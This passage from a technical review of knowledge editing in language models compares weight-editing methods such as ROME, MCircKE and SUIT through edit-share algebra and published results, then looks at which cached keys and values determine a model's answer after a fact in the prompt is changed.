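If the old fact survives elsewhere in the model, it could still influence questions that use the fact only as an intermediate step. After an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris, a model may answer "Paris" when asked for the city but still name the mayor of Seattle when asked who runs the city where the Space Needle stands. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference on 3,000 cases from MQuAKE, a benchmark of questions that take two to four steps. ROME-edited GPT-2 XL answered 61.5% of direct questions correctly but only 12.5% of multi-step ones.

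They argue that an editor has to change the routes that carry a fact into later reasoning as well as the place that stores it. To find these routes, they treat the model as a network whose nodes are attention matrices and feed-forward layers and whose edges carry one node's output to another. They compare a chained prompt, such as one asking for the head of state of Fernando Santos's country, with a version that names Lionel Messi instead. Each edge e receives a score, the change in its activation between the two prompts multiplied by an average gradient:

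$$\phi(e) \approx (x_e^{\text{clean}} - x_e^{\text{corrupt}})\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{n=1}^{m} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_e}\Big|_{n/m}$$

The gradients come from m = 5 points between the corrupted input and the clean one, and $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss on the answer. The circuit consists of the highest-scoring edges, of which there are 10,000 in GPT-2 XL.

In a worked example, the two-step circuit included many components in the middle and late layers that were inactive for the corresponding one-step question. Across 100 cases in GPT-2 Large, heads that mainly affected the intermediate answer tended to be in earlier layers than heads that mainly affected the final answer.

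Their method, MCircKE, trains small low-rank updates on the edited fact, but only for matrices in the circuit. On GPT-2 XL it raised multi-step accuracy to 49.0% and direct accuracy to 73.9%. They also compared the choice of matrices on 1,000 cases with GPT-2 Large:

| What the training updates | Direct questions | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 61.4 | 39.3 |
| Feed-forward layers only | 58.9 | 26.0 |
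| Random edges | 26.4 | 15.1 |
| Circuit | 73.2 | 67.7 |

Training only the feed-forward layers works almost as well as training the whole model when the questions are direct, but much worse when they take several steps. This supports the view that attention has to change too, though a run that updated only the circuit's attention matrices would be more informative, because the circuit also contains feed-forward layers. The comparison with ROME is less fair because Zhao and colleagues find the circuit with a prompt that already chains the reasoning steps together. Their method therefore has information about how the model will use the fact, whereas ROME is given only the fact.

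Some of ROME's failures also have a simpler explanation, which is that the prompt doesn't name the edited subject. If an editor changes the mayor of Seattle, a question about the mayor of the Space Needle's city doesn't contain "Seattle", so no token in the prompt is the last token of the edited subject. The edit can then help only if the model internally produces a memory key close to k* in the layer that ROME edited, and the model may not represent Seattle until after that layer.

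CaKE, an earlier method, changes the routes without mapping a circuit. It trains the model on generated examples that use the new fact in several steps. It scored 40.5% on multi-step questions in GPT-2 XL. On the larger GPT-J, it scored 56.3%, close to the 59.3% of MCircKE, which maps a circuit first.

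## Is the edited token the one closest to the edit target?

ROME builds its edit of the Space Needle on the memory key at "le", so it is natural to think of "le" as the token closest to what the edit aims at. Whether that is true depends on what one compares:

- Whose memory key is nearest the edit key k*?
- Whose output from the edited matrix changes most?
- Whose output ends up nearest the edit vector v*?
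- Whose state most resembles the new object o*, here "Paris"?

"Le" is usually the answer to the question about memory keys, with some striking exceptions, but not necessarily to the other three. Researchers have measured key similarity and output changes directly, though not for every token of an edited prompt. Nobody appears to have measured each token's distance from v* or its resemblance to o*, so those answers rest on the algebra of the update and indirect evidence.

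### The edit share

The edit share α(k), the fraction of the full change that reaches a token, follows from multiplying the edited matrix by the token's memory key k:

$$\hat{W}k = Wk + \alpha(k)\,(v^* - Wk^*), \qquad \alpha(k) = \frac{k^{*\top} C^{-1} k}{k^{*\top} C^{-1} k^*}$$

In the earlier two-dimensional example, with C = diag(4, 1), k* = (2, 1) and v* = (0, 3), the full change is (−2, 2) and the share of a key $(k_1, k_2)$ is $(0.5k_1 + k_2)/2$.

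| Memory key | Distance from k* | Edit share | Output before | Output after | Final distance from v* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 0 | 1 | (2, 1) | (0, 3) | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | 2.2 |
| (0, 2) | 2.2 | 1 | (0, 2) | (−2, 4) | 2.2 |
| (0, 3) | 2.8 | 1.5 | (0, 3) | (−3, 6) | 4.2 |

The key (2, 0) is close to k* but receives only half the change, while (0, 2) is more than twice as far away and receives all of it. The key (0, 3) is the farthest from k*, yet its output moves 1.5 times as far as the edited token's. That output was exactly v* before the edit and ends up the farthest from v* after it.

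To see why, rescale the keys with $C^{-1/2}$, which researchers call whitening. In the example this halves the first coordinate. If θ is the angle between the whitened keys $\tilde{k}$ and $\tilde{k}^*$, the share is

$$\alpha(k) = \cos\theta\;\frac{\|\tilde{k}\|}{\|\tilde{k}^*\|}$$

For (0, 3), the cosine is 0.71 and the whitened key is 2.12 times as long as that of k*, so its share is 0.71 × 2.12 ≈ 1.5. A long key can therefore have a large share even if it points in a rather different direction.

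In the example, k* is the only key that yields v*, because the edited matrix is invertible. A real $W_{proj}$ is not invertible. In GPT-2 XL, it maps a key of 6,400 numbers to an output of 1,600, so a key can change in at least 4,800 independent directions without affecting the output, and many other keys could in principle yield v*. In general, the output for a key k differs from v* by $\hat{W}(k - k^*)$, so only a token whose key equals k* is certain to yield v*.

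k* is the average of the keys computed after several prefixes, and the share is linear in k, so the shares of the prefixed keys average exactly 1. Unless these shares are all equal, the output at "le" moves too far after some prefixes and not far enough after others.

### Keys of the same subject in different contexts

In *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) compared memory keys in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct when the same fact was presented as a statement, a question and an instruction. (Several of them also worked on RETS, the editor that takes its key from the relation.) The subject's keys had an average cosine similarity of 0.88 to 0.92 across these forms, while keys of different subjects averaged about 0.04. This agrees with Duan and colleagues' result for GPT-J. By this measure, the last token of the edited subject is much closer to k* than the last token of another name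 is.

However, a high cosine similarity doesn't guarantee a similar edit share. In the example, (2, 0) and (1, 1) are both one unit away from k*, but their shares are 0.5 and 0.75. The stored keys vary less in the second coordinate, so $C^{-1}$ gives more weight to differences in that coordinate. Liu and colleagues call this effect the covariance trap. They measured how the update's contribution to the output changes when a question or an instruction replaces the original statement. The average change had length 26.1, which fell to 17.4 when they replaced C with the identity matrix. Using the identity matrix also changes how strongly the formula limits an edit, so the shape of C may not explain the whole difference.

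Liu and colleagues then tested how much an output can differ from v* before the model loses the new answer. They added random noise to the vector and required 90% of answers to remain correct. For single edits, the noise could reach a length of 92.9. When one vector encoded several facts about the same subject, the limit was only 23.3. A change of 26.1 is therefore harmless for a typical single edit but slightly too large for a joint one, and they conclude that this is why joint edits fail on questions and instructions.

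This is the nearest thing to a measurement of closeness to v*, but it is incomplete. Random noise spreads over all directions, whereas a different prompt shifts the output in particular directions, so a shift of the same length could do more or less damage than the noise. The figure of 26.1 also covers only what the update adds, not the change in the old matrix's output. In the example, replacing k* with (2, 0) changes the update's contribution by 1.4, but the output ends up 2.2 away from v*.

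### Other names for the same subject

The subject's key changes much more when its name changes. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Keys to Robust Edits*, using layer 5 of Llama-2-7B and 100 CounterFact facts. They had a language model write ten variants of each subject's name, such as "Republic of Slovenia" for "Slovenia". They also shuffled the name's tokens and placed 512 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text in the prompt. Their measure is the dot product of whitened keys, divided by the original key's dot product with itself, so it is essentially the edit share.

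The value generally fell from 1 to below 0.4 for reworded and shuffled names, in some cases to the level of random keys. It ranged from 0.2 to 0.9 with the long context. The table shows how often the new object was the model's top answer after a ROME edit, and the results after Yan and colleagues added an adapter that moves the keys of altered names towards k*.

| Test prompt | ROME | ROME with the adapter |
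|---|---|---|
| Original | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Long unrelated context | 89.8 | 91.3 |
| Reworded subject | 62.6 | 75.5 |
| Shuffled subject | 13.7 | 28.7 |

The adapter had not seen these variants in training. On variants it had seen, ROME's success with reworded subjects rose from 61.0% to 88.0%. The increase is good evidence that distant keys cause many of the failures, because the adapter was trained only to move keys and was never given the new object. The adapter lowered the score for facts that should stay the same by only 1.5 points. The shuffled names are a questionable test, though, because "Needle Space" is not a name for the Space Needle, and an edit could reasonably leave the answer unchanged.

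ROME still succeeds with most reworded names even though their shares are usually below 0.4, so a token doesn't need to be very close to k* for the edit to work. One likely reason is that the edit is stronger than it needs to be. Suppose "Seattle" leads "Paris" by 3 in the logits and a full edit shifts the difference by 10 toward "Paris". If the effect is proportional to the share, a share of 0.4 is enough for "Paris" to win by 1, while at 0.2 "Seattle" still leads by 1. Yan and colleagues found that the output vectors ROME installs in Llama-2-7B are considerably longer than the ones they replace, which fits this explanation.

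### Other subjects with a large share

The opposite problem is a large share at the wrong name. In *Knowledge in Superposition*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) calculated the edit share, under another name, for all pairs among 128 CounterFact subjects, at every layer of eleven models from the GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama families. Most values were close to zero, and they clustered more tightly around zero in larger models, but every layer had some pairs with clearly non-zero shares.

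The names of the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky had a share above 0.95 in layer 0 of four GPT models, and 1.00 in GPT-J. An edit in layer 0 that changes Mayakovsky's native language to French also makes the model give French as Bukovsky's. "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" also had a share of 1.00 in GPT-J.

Hu and colleagues explain such pairs by saying that the subjects are related. A simpler explanation is that both names in each pair end in the same characters, and probably in the same token. In layer 0, the vector at that token has passed through only one attention layer, so it may contain little about the rest of the name. Editors normally use later layers, where the names within these two pairs may be easier to tell apart. But Hu and colleagues found other overlapping pairs in later layers, and generally more overlap than in early ones.

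Yan and colleagues searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for unrelated tokens whose keys resemble those of CounterFact subjects. The best match for Michael Jordan was "Kobe" in a passage about career assists, and for the BMW Z3 it was another car, the Toyota Celica. They didn't divide these scores by k*'s product with itself, so the scores can't show whether "Kobe" would receive a tenth of an edit to Jordan, all of it, or more. A search through so much text will also turn up extreme cases. Still, the search shows which unrelated tokens an edit is most likely to affect.

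The two studies differ on why most subjects are well separated. Hu and colleagues found keys close to right angles only after whitening, and not in the raw keys of two Llama 3 models. Liu and colleagues found that the raw keys of different subjects were almost at right angles in Qwen2.5, with similar results in Llama 3.1, and concluded that editors don't need C to protect other subjects. Hu and colleagues measured angles in the last layer, which may explain the difference. In Liu and colleagues' own tests, their editor without C scored 63.3 on unrelated facts, compared with 63.8 for the best earlier method for joint edits. But a few pairs of subjects can overlap heavily even when the average similarity is 0.04, and C or some other safeguard has to handle those pairs.

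### When the edited token is far from its own edit key

The mismatch is largest when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt. The first token can attend only to itself, and in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J its memory key is quite different from the key of the same word later in a text. The averaged k* can therefore be very different from the subject's key in the plain prompt.

This difference made some edits ruin the whole model. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, and Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, independently traced the damage to ROME's published code, which doesn't quite follow the formula. It uses the averaged key $\bar{k}$ in some places and the key from the plain prompt, $k^u$, in others. The share becomes

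$$\alpha_{\text{code}}(k) = \frac{\bar{k}^{\top} C^{-1} k}{\bar{k}^{\top} C^{-1} k^u}$$

With this version, the subject in the plain prompt always has a share of 1 and reaches v* exactly. But if $\bar{k}$ and $k^u$ overlap very little, the denominator is close to zero and other tokens get very large shares. In the example, if $\bar{k}$ = (2, 1) and $k^u$ = (1.8, −0.8), the denominator is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, so a token with the key (2, 1) has a share of 20.

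Yang and colleagues measured the denominators in real edits. In GPT-2 XL, the denominators averaged 9.60 for ordinary facts and 0.04 for facts whose edits ruined the model, a 240-fold difference, while the numerators differed only by a factor of about two. The worst of these edits raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text from 69 to 26,085. When the researchers used the averaged key throughout, the highest perplexity was 71.

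The correction stopped the damage, but it also revealed how poorly k* represented the subject. With consistent keys, the edit succeeded on only 5.19% of these facts in GPT-2 XL and 30.59% in GPT-J. Yang and colleagues then put a random prefix in front of each test prompt, so that the subject was no longer the first token. Success rose to 100% in both models. The edited weights and the subject were the same in both tests, so the prefix must have brought the key close enough to k*. (Paraphrase scores stayed low, at 16.88% in GPT-2 XL and 32.94% in GPT-J.)

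Llama models largely avoid the problem because their tokenisers add a special token at the start of the input. Without that token, the models fail in the same way. The few facts that caused a collapse in Llama-2-7B instead have subjects that end in a full stop, a pattern Yang and colleagues could not explain.

Gupta and colleagues also compared two consistent versions of ROME, one using only the averaged key and one using only the key from the plain prompt. Over 5,000 separate edits in GPT-2 XL, the averaged key scored 95.75 on paraphrases and the plain key scored 88.67. On the original prompts, the plain key scored slightly higher, at 99.68 compared with 98.98. The averaged key matches no prompt exactly, but it is reasonably close to the subject's key in many prompts, so it is more useful for an edit that has to work in varied text.

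### Which tokens move most in ordinary text

In *SUIT*, Park, Kim and Jo (2025) measured how much an edit changes each token's representation. They edited 1,000 CounterFact facts in Llama 3 8B, in ten batches of 100, using MEMIT, AlphaEdit and their own method, SUIT. They then ran a news article through the original and edited models and measured the change in the residual stream at each token in the last edited layer.

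After 1,000 edits, the last token of a name in a sample article generally moved more than the surrounding words, as with "OS" in "NOS" and "ner" in "Donner". The names moved because their keys resemble subject keys in general. This is not direct proof that the edited token changes most, because the measurement shows the combined effect of all the edits rather than the effect of one edit on a prompt about its own subject.

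Even small shares can add up this way. If 1,000 edits each have a share of 0.01 at an unrelated name, and they push the output in directions unrelated to one another, together they move it by about 0.01 · √1,000 ≈ 0.32 times the full change of one edit.

Park and colleagues looked for the part of the key responsible for this. They extracted the directions that are strongest across the keys of 10,000 names, then split every key into a common part along those directions and a remainder specific to the name. On prompts about neighbouring subjects, the common part accounted for 68% of MEMIT's change in squared length and 81% of AlphaEdit's. On the edited prompts, it accounted for only 28% and 46%. Much of the unwanted change therefore comes from what "le" shares with the last tokens of other names.

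SUIT removes the common part before it computes the update, so its edit key is deliberately not the subject's own key. The simplest version of the formula, without C, shows why the edit still works. Take a subject with the key (2, 1), and let the first coordinate be the part that all names share. Removing it leaves the edit key (0, 1). The subject's share is

$$\frac{(0,1)\cdot(2,1)}{(0,1)\cdot(0,1)} = 1$$

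so the subject still receives the full change. Another name with the key (2, 0) has a share of 0, whereas an edit built on (2, 1) would have given it 4/5. The subject is now two units away from the edit key, farther than a token with the key (0, 0), which isn't affected at all.

In Llama 3, SUIT succeeded on 99.7% of edited prompts and left 74.2% of neighbouring facts intact, compared with 28.2% for MEMIT and 31.0% for AlphaEdit. SUIT also uses a different method to compute the change it installs, so the improvement doesn't come from the edit key alone. But the success rate shows that an edit can work reliably even when its edit key is not close to the subject's own key.

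An experimenter could find which token changes most after a single edit by computing α(k) for every token of the edited prompt, which takes one run of the model. In "The Space Needle is located in the city of", α(k) would probably be near 1 at "le" and much smaller elsewhere, because words such as "city" have quite different keys. None of these studies reports this comparison.

### Why v* need not resemble "Paris"

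Nothing in ROME's search for v* rewards resemblance to the model's representation of Paris.

Yan and colleagues work out the minimum that v* has to achieve in a simplified model, where a single attention layer connects the edited layer directly to the prediction. Let $u_{\text{new}}$ and $u_{\text{old}}$ be the unembedding vectors of "Paris" and "Seattle". If "Seattle" leads by $g_1$ before the edit and "Paris" should lead by $g_2$ afterwards, the edit needs

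$$(u_{\text{new}} - u_{\text{old}})^{\top}\, W_O W_V\, (v^* - Wk^*) > g_1 + g_2$$

This is a lower bound, since an attention weight below 1 means the vector must be larger. The left side is a single dot product, so it restricts v* along one direction and leaves the other 1,599 dimensions of GPT-2 XL free. For instance, if that direction is (0, 1) and the required product is 5, the changes (0, 5) and (20, 5) both qualify, although the second has a cosine similarity of only 0.24 with the required direction. The required direction is the one that the head's matrices convert into a preference for "Paris" over "Seattle", which is not the direction of "Paris" itself.

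A test by Park and colleagues confirms that the useful part of an edit isn't confined to one direction. For each of 1,000 edits in Llama 3, they searched for the two directions that work best for installing the new object, then split the ordinary edit's change to the residual stream into the part along those directions and the rest. The part along the two directions had only 24% of the change's squared length, but adding it alone gave the new object a probability of 0.67. Adding only the rest raised the probability to 0.59. Because they chose the directions for their effect on the answer, the 24% doesn't measure how much the change resembles the new object.

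*STEAM* (2025) treats the lack of resemblance as a fault. It argues that the usual search improves the answer without connecting the edited fact to the model's existing knowledge about the new object. The method collects facts about the new object that the model can confirm, builds an approximate internal representation of the object from them, and adds a penalty that pulls the edited fact towards this representation in the middle layers. The penalty would be unnecessary if v* already ended up near this representation. This is indirect evidence from the design of the search, and a direct test would compare ordinary edit vectors with the same representation.

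Other tokens are better candidates than the edited token, "le", for the one that most resembles the new object, o*. After a successful edit, the final state at "of" has "Paris" as its top prediction by definition. If the word "Paris" appears elsewhere in the text, the state at that word starts from the embedding of "Paris" itself. The edited token also comes to resemble o* somewhat, as Xie and colleagues showed with the logit lens.

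Resembling o* doesn't make a token trigger the edit, either. The edited matrix responds to memory keys, which have 6,400 coordinates in GPT-2 XL, while v* has 1,600, so the distance between a key and v* is undefined. (This isn't apparent in the two-dimensional example, where both have two coordinates.) This is consistent with ROME's edits working in only one direction. After an edit that placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, GPT-2 still wrote about the Colosseum, as an unedited model would, when a prompt named Rome but not the tower. Prompts about Paris could still lead it to place the Eiffel Tower there. The word "Rome" is the closest match to the new object that a prompt can contain, but its key evidently has too small a share to trigger the edit.

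## When the fact is edited in the prompt: which cached keys and values change, and which matter

Suppose a model has read a long passage that places the Space Needle in Seattle and stored its keys and values in the KV cache. Someone then makes a prompt edit, replacing "Seattle" with "Paris". Reprocessing all the text is slow, so engineers want to know which stored vectors they can keep. Their experiments also help show whether the edited token is the one that determines the answer. Apart from one 2024 paper, the evidence comes from 2026 preprints that name no journal or conference, so they have probably not been peer reviewed.

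### What the causal mask leaves unchanged

Because of the causal mask, every key and value before the edited token stays identical in every layer. Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, measured the difference there as exactly 0.0. (A weight edit offers no such guarantee, because it can alter earlier positions too.)

The change spreads layer by layer from the edited token onward. The first layer computes its keys and values directly from the token embeddings, so only the edited token's key and value change there, provided the new word has as many tokens as the old one. The first layer's attention then passes the new value to later tokens, so their keys and values can differ from the second layer up.

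How much a head passes on depends on its attention weight. If the weights stayed the same, replacing the token at position p would change the head's output at a later position i by

$$\Delta\,\text{head}_i = A_{ip}\,W_O\,(v'_p - v_p)$$

where $v_p$ and $v'_p$ are the old and new attention values. If the head spreads its attention equally over ten tokens, it passes on a tenth of the change. Over a thousand tokens, it passes on a thousandth. We would therefore expect the change to fade with distance. But a head that searches for a particular word can attend strongly to it from far away, and tokens in between can relay the change.

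### Separating position from content

If the new word is "New York City" instead of "Paris", the later tokens also move. Most current models encode position by rotating pairs of coordinates in each query and key, through an angle that grows with the token's position (rotary position embedding, or RoPE). Suppose one pair rotates by 45 degrees per position. Moving the token by two positions turns this part of its key by 90 degrees, so its cosine similarity with the old version falls to zero even if the content is the same. Undoing the old rotation R and applying the new one removes this error exactly:

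$$k^{\text{corrected}} = R(\text{new position})\,R(\text{old position})^{-1}\,k^{\text{old}}$$

The rotation doesn't apply to attention values, so any change in a value is a change of content.

In *PatchKV*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of change in three models. They replaced a span in the middle of a long prompt, left the text after it unchanged, and compared that text's old keys and values with freshly computed ones. The table gives the cosine similarities.

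| | Just after the edit | At the far end of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 0.68–0.75 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Keys, corrected for position | 0.90–0.94 | 0.994–0.997 |

The content of both keys and values changes most near the edit, and the distance at which the change levels off differs between models. Keys seem to change less than values, perhaps partly because keys often share a large component, which makes any two of them look similar.

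Even a small change in cached keys and values can affect the continuation. Yang and colleagues recomputed the tokens near the edit, then also recomputed extra blocks of tokens, choosing the same number of blocks in several ways. Recomputing only the nearby tokens reproduced the exact continuation in 81% to 87% of cases. Adding the blocks that had received the most attention, which were mostly far from the edit, raised this to 95% to 97%. Adding blocks near the edit, random blocks or blocks that had received little attention gave no consistent improvement.

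A token far from the edit can look almost unchanged but have a different effect. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but a head that reads only the second coordinate receives opposite signals from them.

### An order's status and a rule about it

Li tested which stored vectors determine a decision. A customer-service prompt contains a field with an order's status and a rule that only pending orders can be cancelled. Changing the status from "pending" to "shipped" should change the model's decision from cancelling to refusing. In one published prompt of this kind, the field is the customer's account role, and its value takes up two of about 958 tokens. The rule and thirty irrelevant instructions come after the value.

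The experiment compares four states of the cache:

| Cache | The field's keys and values | Keys and values after the field |
|---|---|---|
| Stale | old | old |
| Field only | new | old |
| Full downstream | new | recomputed |
| Oracle | from a clean run with the new status | from the same run |

If d measures how strongly the model favours the new decision, the recovery of a cache is

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{d_{\text{cache}} - d_{\text{stale}}}{d_{\text{oracle}} - d_{\text{stale}}}$$

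A recovery of 0 means the model behaves as if the status had not changed, and 1 means it fully adopts the new decision. The field-only cache had a recovery of −0.028 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.005 in Gemma-2-9B, so both models still made the old decision even though the new status was in their caches. The full-downstream cache necessarily reached 1.0, because recomputing everything from the field onward gives the same cache as a clean run.

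Li attributes this to prefill, when the model processes the prompt before answering. As the model reads the rule, it combines the rule with the status and stores the result in the tokens that follow. Li calls these results "notes". The most influential notes were at the punctuation that ends the rule and in the final instruction just before the answer.

The later tokens might instead hold only a copy of the status. To test this, Li kept the field the same and changed one word in the rule, so that the rule applied to a different value and the correct decision reversed. Refreshing only the changed word recovered almost none of the new decision (a fraction between −0.007 and 0.007), while transplanting the later states recovered all of it.

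This test alone doesn't rule out copying, because the later tokens could hold separate copies of the field and the changed word, which the model compares only at the end. The timing of the decision is better evidence against copying. A linear probe could read the decision from a later token about twelve layers before the decision was settled at the final token. The decision depends on whether the field matches the value named in the rule, and a linear probe generally can't detect such a match from two separate copies, so the model had apparently already made the comparison.

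Li's claim that the field's own keys and values drive less than 1% of the decision does not hold for all of the study's own results. Field-only recovery was 0.137 in Mistral-7B, and in Llama-3.1-70B it was 0.55 when the edited field was part of a block of user information close to the question. The Llama test used both a larger model and a different field position from the main experiment, so we can't tell which made the field more influential.

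### Transplanting eight tokens

If a few tokens hold the decision, transplanting their entries from a clean cache should be enough to change it. Li ranked the later positions by the effect of transplanting each one alone, then transplanted the top eight together. The table shows the recovery, with eight random later positions for comparison.

| Model | Top eight positions | Eight random positions |
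|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.009 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.74 | 0.035 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.79 | 0.005 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.94 | 0.53 |

In the first three models, the decision depended on a few particular tokens. In Gemma and Mistral, which Li tested on a somewhat different task, eight random tokens recovered about half of the decision, so the information was much less concentrated.

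In the false-note test, the field keeps its original status, and the experimenter overwrites the later states with states from a prompt that leads to the opposite decision. The overwritten states determined the models' decisions almost completely, with recoveries of 0.98 to 1.02 in the Qwen and Llama models. The field-only test is nearly the reverse of this setup, but in both tests the field and the later tokens disagree, and the decision matches the later tokens. Overwriting only the eight strongest positions was enough to reverse most decisions.

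In Llama-3.1-8B, attention layers contributed about 60% of the difference between the two decisions at a note position. At the final token, transplanting the outputs of twelve late heads recovered 0.78 of the decision, while transplanting those of twelve random heads recovered almost nothing. The late heads attend to the note positions much as the extraction heads described by Geva and colleagues attend to the last subject token. The head experiments used only twelve prompts, but Li found a similarly small set of reading heads in four model families.

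### The tokens that change most are not the ones to repair

A cache can be updated with less compute by recomputing only the tokens whose keys and values have changed most. Li tried this on eight decision tasks with Qwen3-8B, recomputing about 15% of the tokens in the style of CacheBlend, an earlier caching system. The model's probability of making the right decision was 0.13, compared with 1.00 after recomputing everything and 0.00 after refreshing only the field.

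Choosing which tokens to recompute by their effect on the decision worked better, but not reliably. Recomputing about four tokens was enough in Qwen3-8B, but Qwen3-4B needed more than 64. This method also requires measuring those effects first.

Li's experiment covers only one model and eight tasks, but it directly tests whether the size of a change identifies the tokens that matter, and size failed badly. Size did better in the PatchKV results, where repairing only the region of greatest change still reproduced most continuations exactly, and also repairing tokens chosen by attention recovered most of the rest. However, many of those continuations may not have depended on the edited text, while every task in Li's experiment did.

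### Why reasoning makes the edited field matter again

Refreshing only the field worked when Qwen3-8B reasoned step by step before deciding. For the same model and edit, recovery rose from 0.00 without this reasoning to 1.00 with it. Each reasoning token can attend to the field again, so the model can draw its conclusion from the new value.

In one published run with the account-role prompt, the model wrote 926 tokens of reasoning before reaching the right decision, compared with 249 when the whole cache was clean. With a completely stale cache, it reasoned for 269 tokens and still acted on the old role, so reasoning helps only if the field is up to date. How fully reasoning repairs the decision varies between models, and not simply with their size.

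Stating the new value in a line at the end of the prompt also restored the right decision, without any reasoning. The stale notes were still in the cache, but the final token could attend to the new statement. In a test of different wordings, restating the value worked about as well as saying that it overrides the old one. Telling the model to disregard its earlier conclusion and evaluate the case again worked less well.

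### Reading a stated fact from its own position

*What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (Jumle, 2026) reports a different result on a simpler task. Jumle used prompts such as "My dog's name is Pepper. What's my dog's name?" and versions with the name changed to "Rocky". Jumle then copied the residual stream at one token from the Pepper run into the Rocky run, in one layer or five neighbouring layers, and measured how far the answer moved back towards "Pepper".

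Copying the state at "dog" in the question had no effect in any layer. Copying the state at the name's own position fully shifted the answer in every layer except the late ones.

In the lowest layers this is unsurprising, because copying the state there amounts to replacing the word. By the higher layers, the tokens after the name have already processed "Rocky", but copying the state there still changes the answer to "Pepper", so the model must still be retrieving the name from its position in the prompt.

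Jumle also blocked the answer position from attending to the name in Qwen2.5-1.5B. This removed 59% of the benefit of having the fact in the prompt. The block had this effect only when it covered the last five layers. The remaining information reached the answer through other tokens. The study used seven facts and two small models, and the second model's architecture didn't allow the blocking test. Still, when a fact is stated in the prompt, the subject's position in the question holds no copy of the answer, which is a clear contrast with recall from the weights.

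Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, studied how a falsehood stated in the prompt competes with a fact stored in the model's weights. They gave GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) 10,000 prompts of the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model could complete each sentence correctly without the false statement, but with it, the model ranked the stated answer, such as "Google", above the correct one in 96% of cases.

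In early layers, the logit lens showed "Apple" scoring highest at the subject, where the first feed-forward layer had raised its logit, and "Google" scoring highest at its own token. After six or seven of the twelve layers, information about both answers had reached the end of the prompt, mostly through attention. The attention outputs there increased Google's lead by up to 1.4 logits in a single layer, compared with about 0.75 for the feed-forward outputs. Only the last attention layer favoured "Apple".

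Ortu and colleagues found that all the strongest heads attend to the edited token, "Google", including the heads that favour "Apple". The heads that favour "Apple" lower the score of "Google" more than they raise the score of "Apple". Strong attention to an edited token can therefore lower the score of the answer stated in the prompt. The researchers report consistent results for Pythia-6.9B, but their prompts repeat a sentence almost word for word, which makes copying unusually easy.

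### Looking up a fact or drawing a conclusion from it

The two sets of results fit together if the model treats copying a stated value differently from drawing a conclusion from it. Li ran the field-only test on other kinds of question as well:

| Question | Recovery from refreshing the field alone |
|---|---|
| Decision in conversational wording | −0.012 to 0.054 |
| Two-step lookup | −0.012 to 0.006 |
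| Near-verbatim lookup of one value | 0.25 to 0.63 |

The same method gives a much higher recovery for direct lookup, so differences in method alone can't explain the disagreement between Li and Jumle. A two-step lookup behaves like a decision, although each step only retrieves a stated value. The important difference seems to be whether the model must combine the value with other information.

This explanation still needs a better test, such as refreshing the order's status in a single long prompt and then asking either "What is the status?" or "Can the customer cancel?" Everything before the question would be identical, so only the question could cause a difference in recovery. It would also help to vary how much text follows the field, because Jumle's prompts are only a few words long, while Li's contain hundreds of tokens after the edit.

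Later tokens can also matter in a plain lookup if the prompt contains a second, similar record. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *KVEraser*, inserted two sentences into a long text that gave different "magic numbers" for the same random string. They then tried to make the model forget the first number and answer with the second. (Neither Li nor Liu here is the author of the experiments on the order's status or on IntAttn-Edit.)

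Deleting the first sentence's keys and values could fail completely, even with the later keys corrected for position. Deletion should have been enough if the model read each number only from its own position, but the rest of the text, including the second sentence, could already attend to the first number before it was deleted. Recomputing 15% of that text, either just after the deletion or near the question, wasn't reliable either.

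Their own method leaves the later text's cached keys and values unchanged and trains a small adapter to write new ones into the deleted sentence's positions. Suppose the later tokens contribute 3 to the logit of the old number, but would contribute 1 in a clean cache. The new keys and values then have to contribute −2. The adapter is trained to make the model continue as if it had never read the sentence, not to match this difference directly.

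In Qwen3-8B, this worked almost perfectly for texts of 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. On questions about real documents and on tool selection, it did better than the other shortcuts but worse than recomputing everything. So the edited positions can control the answer if they hold suitable vectors, even where the vectors of an ordinary new word wouldn't be enough. Hase and colleagues found something similar for weight edits, which could succeed in a layer where tracing showed little of the original fact.

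### What the model loses when old records disappear

An outdated record can contain information the model still needs. In *Positions Are Not Facts*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave eight models records such as "Duration = 12 hours", followed by "Duration = 18; use the earlier unit". They then blocked attention to the first record without changing any stored vector.

All eight models now favoured the new answer over the old one more strongly, but six of them gave fewer complete answers. Some left out "hours" or named the wrong unit. The two Gemma models among these six mostly failed to stop writing, often after they had given the right answer. When the experimenters hid only the number 12 and left "hours" visible, every model answered all 60 questions completely.

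They next separated the old record from its traces in later tokens, using 600 cases from MQuAKE in which the prompt states the facts and their updates. In one case, the prompt says that Mike Mignola created the character Abe Sapien and works for Dark Horse Comics. An update changes the creator to Andrew Stanton, who works for Pixar. The model should answer "Pixar" when asked who employs the creator, but "Dark Horse Comics" when the question is about the earlier records.

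The experimenters hid the old creator record in three ways. They blocked attention to it and kept all later states, recomputed the later states with the record hidden, or removed its cache entries and moved the later ones up. The last method corrects the later entries' positions but keeps their content, which was computed with the record visible. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

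| Model | Question about | Later states kept | Later states recomputed | Later states moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | the present | 86.3 | 93.7 | 84.8 |
| | the past | 74.0 | 32.7 | 74.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | the present | 66.3 | 69.7 | 66.8 |
| | the past | 80.2 | 60.3 | 81.3 |
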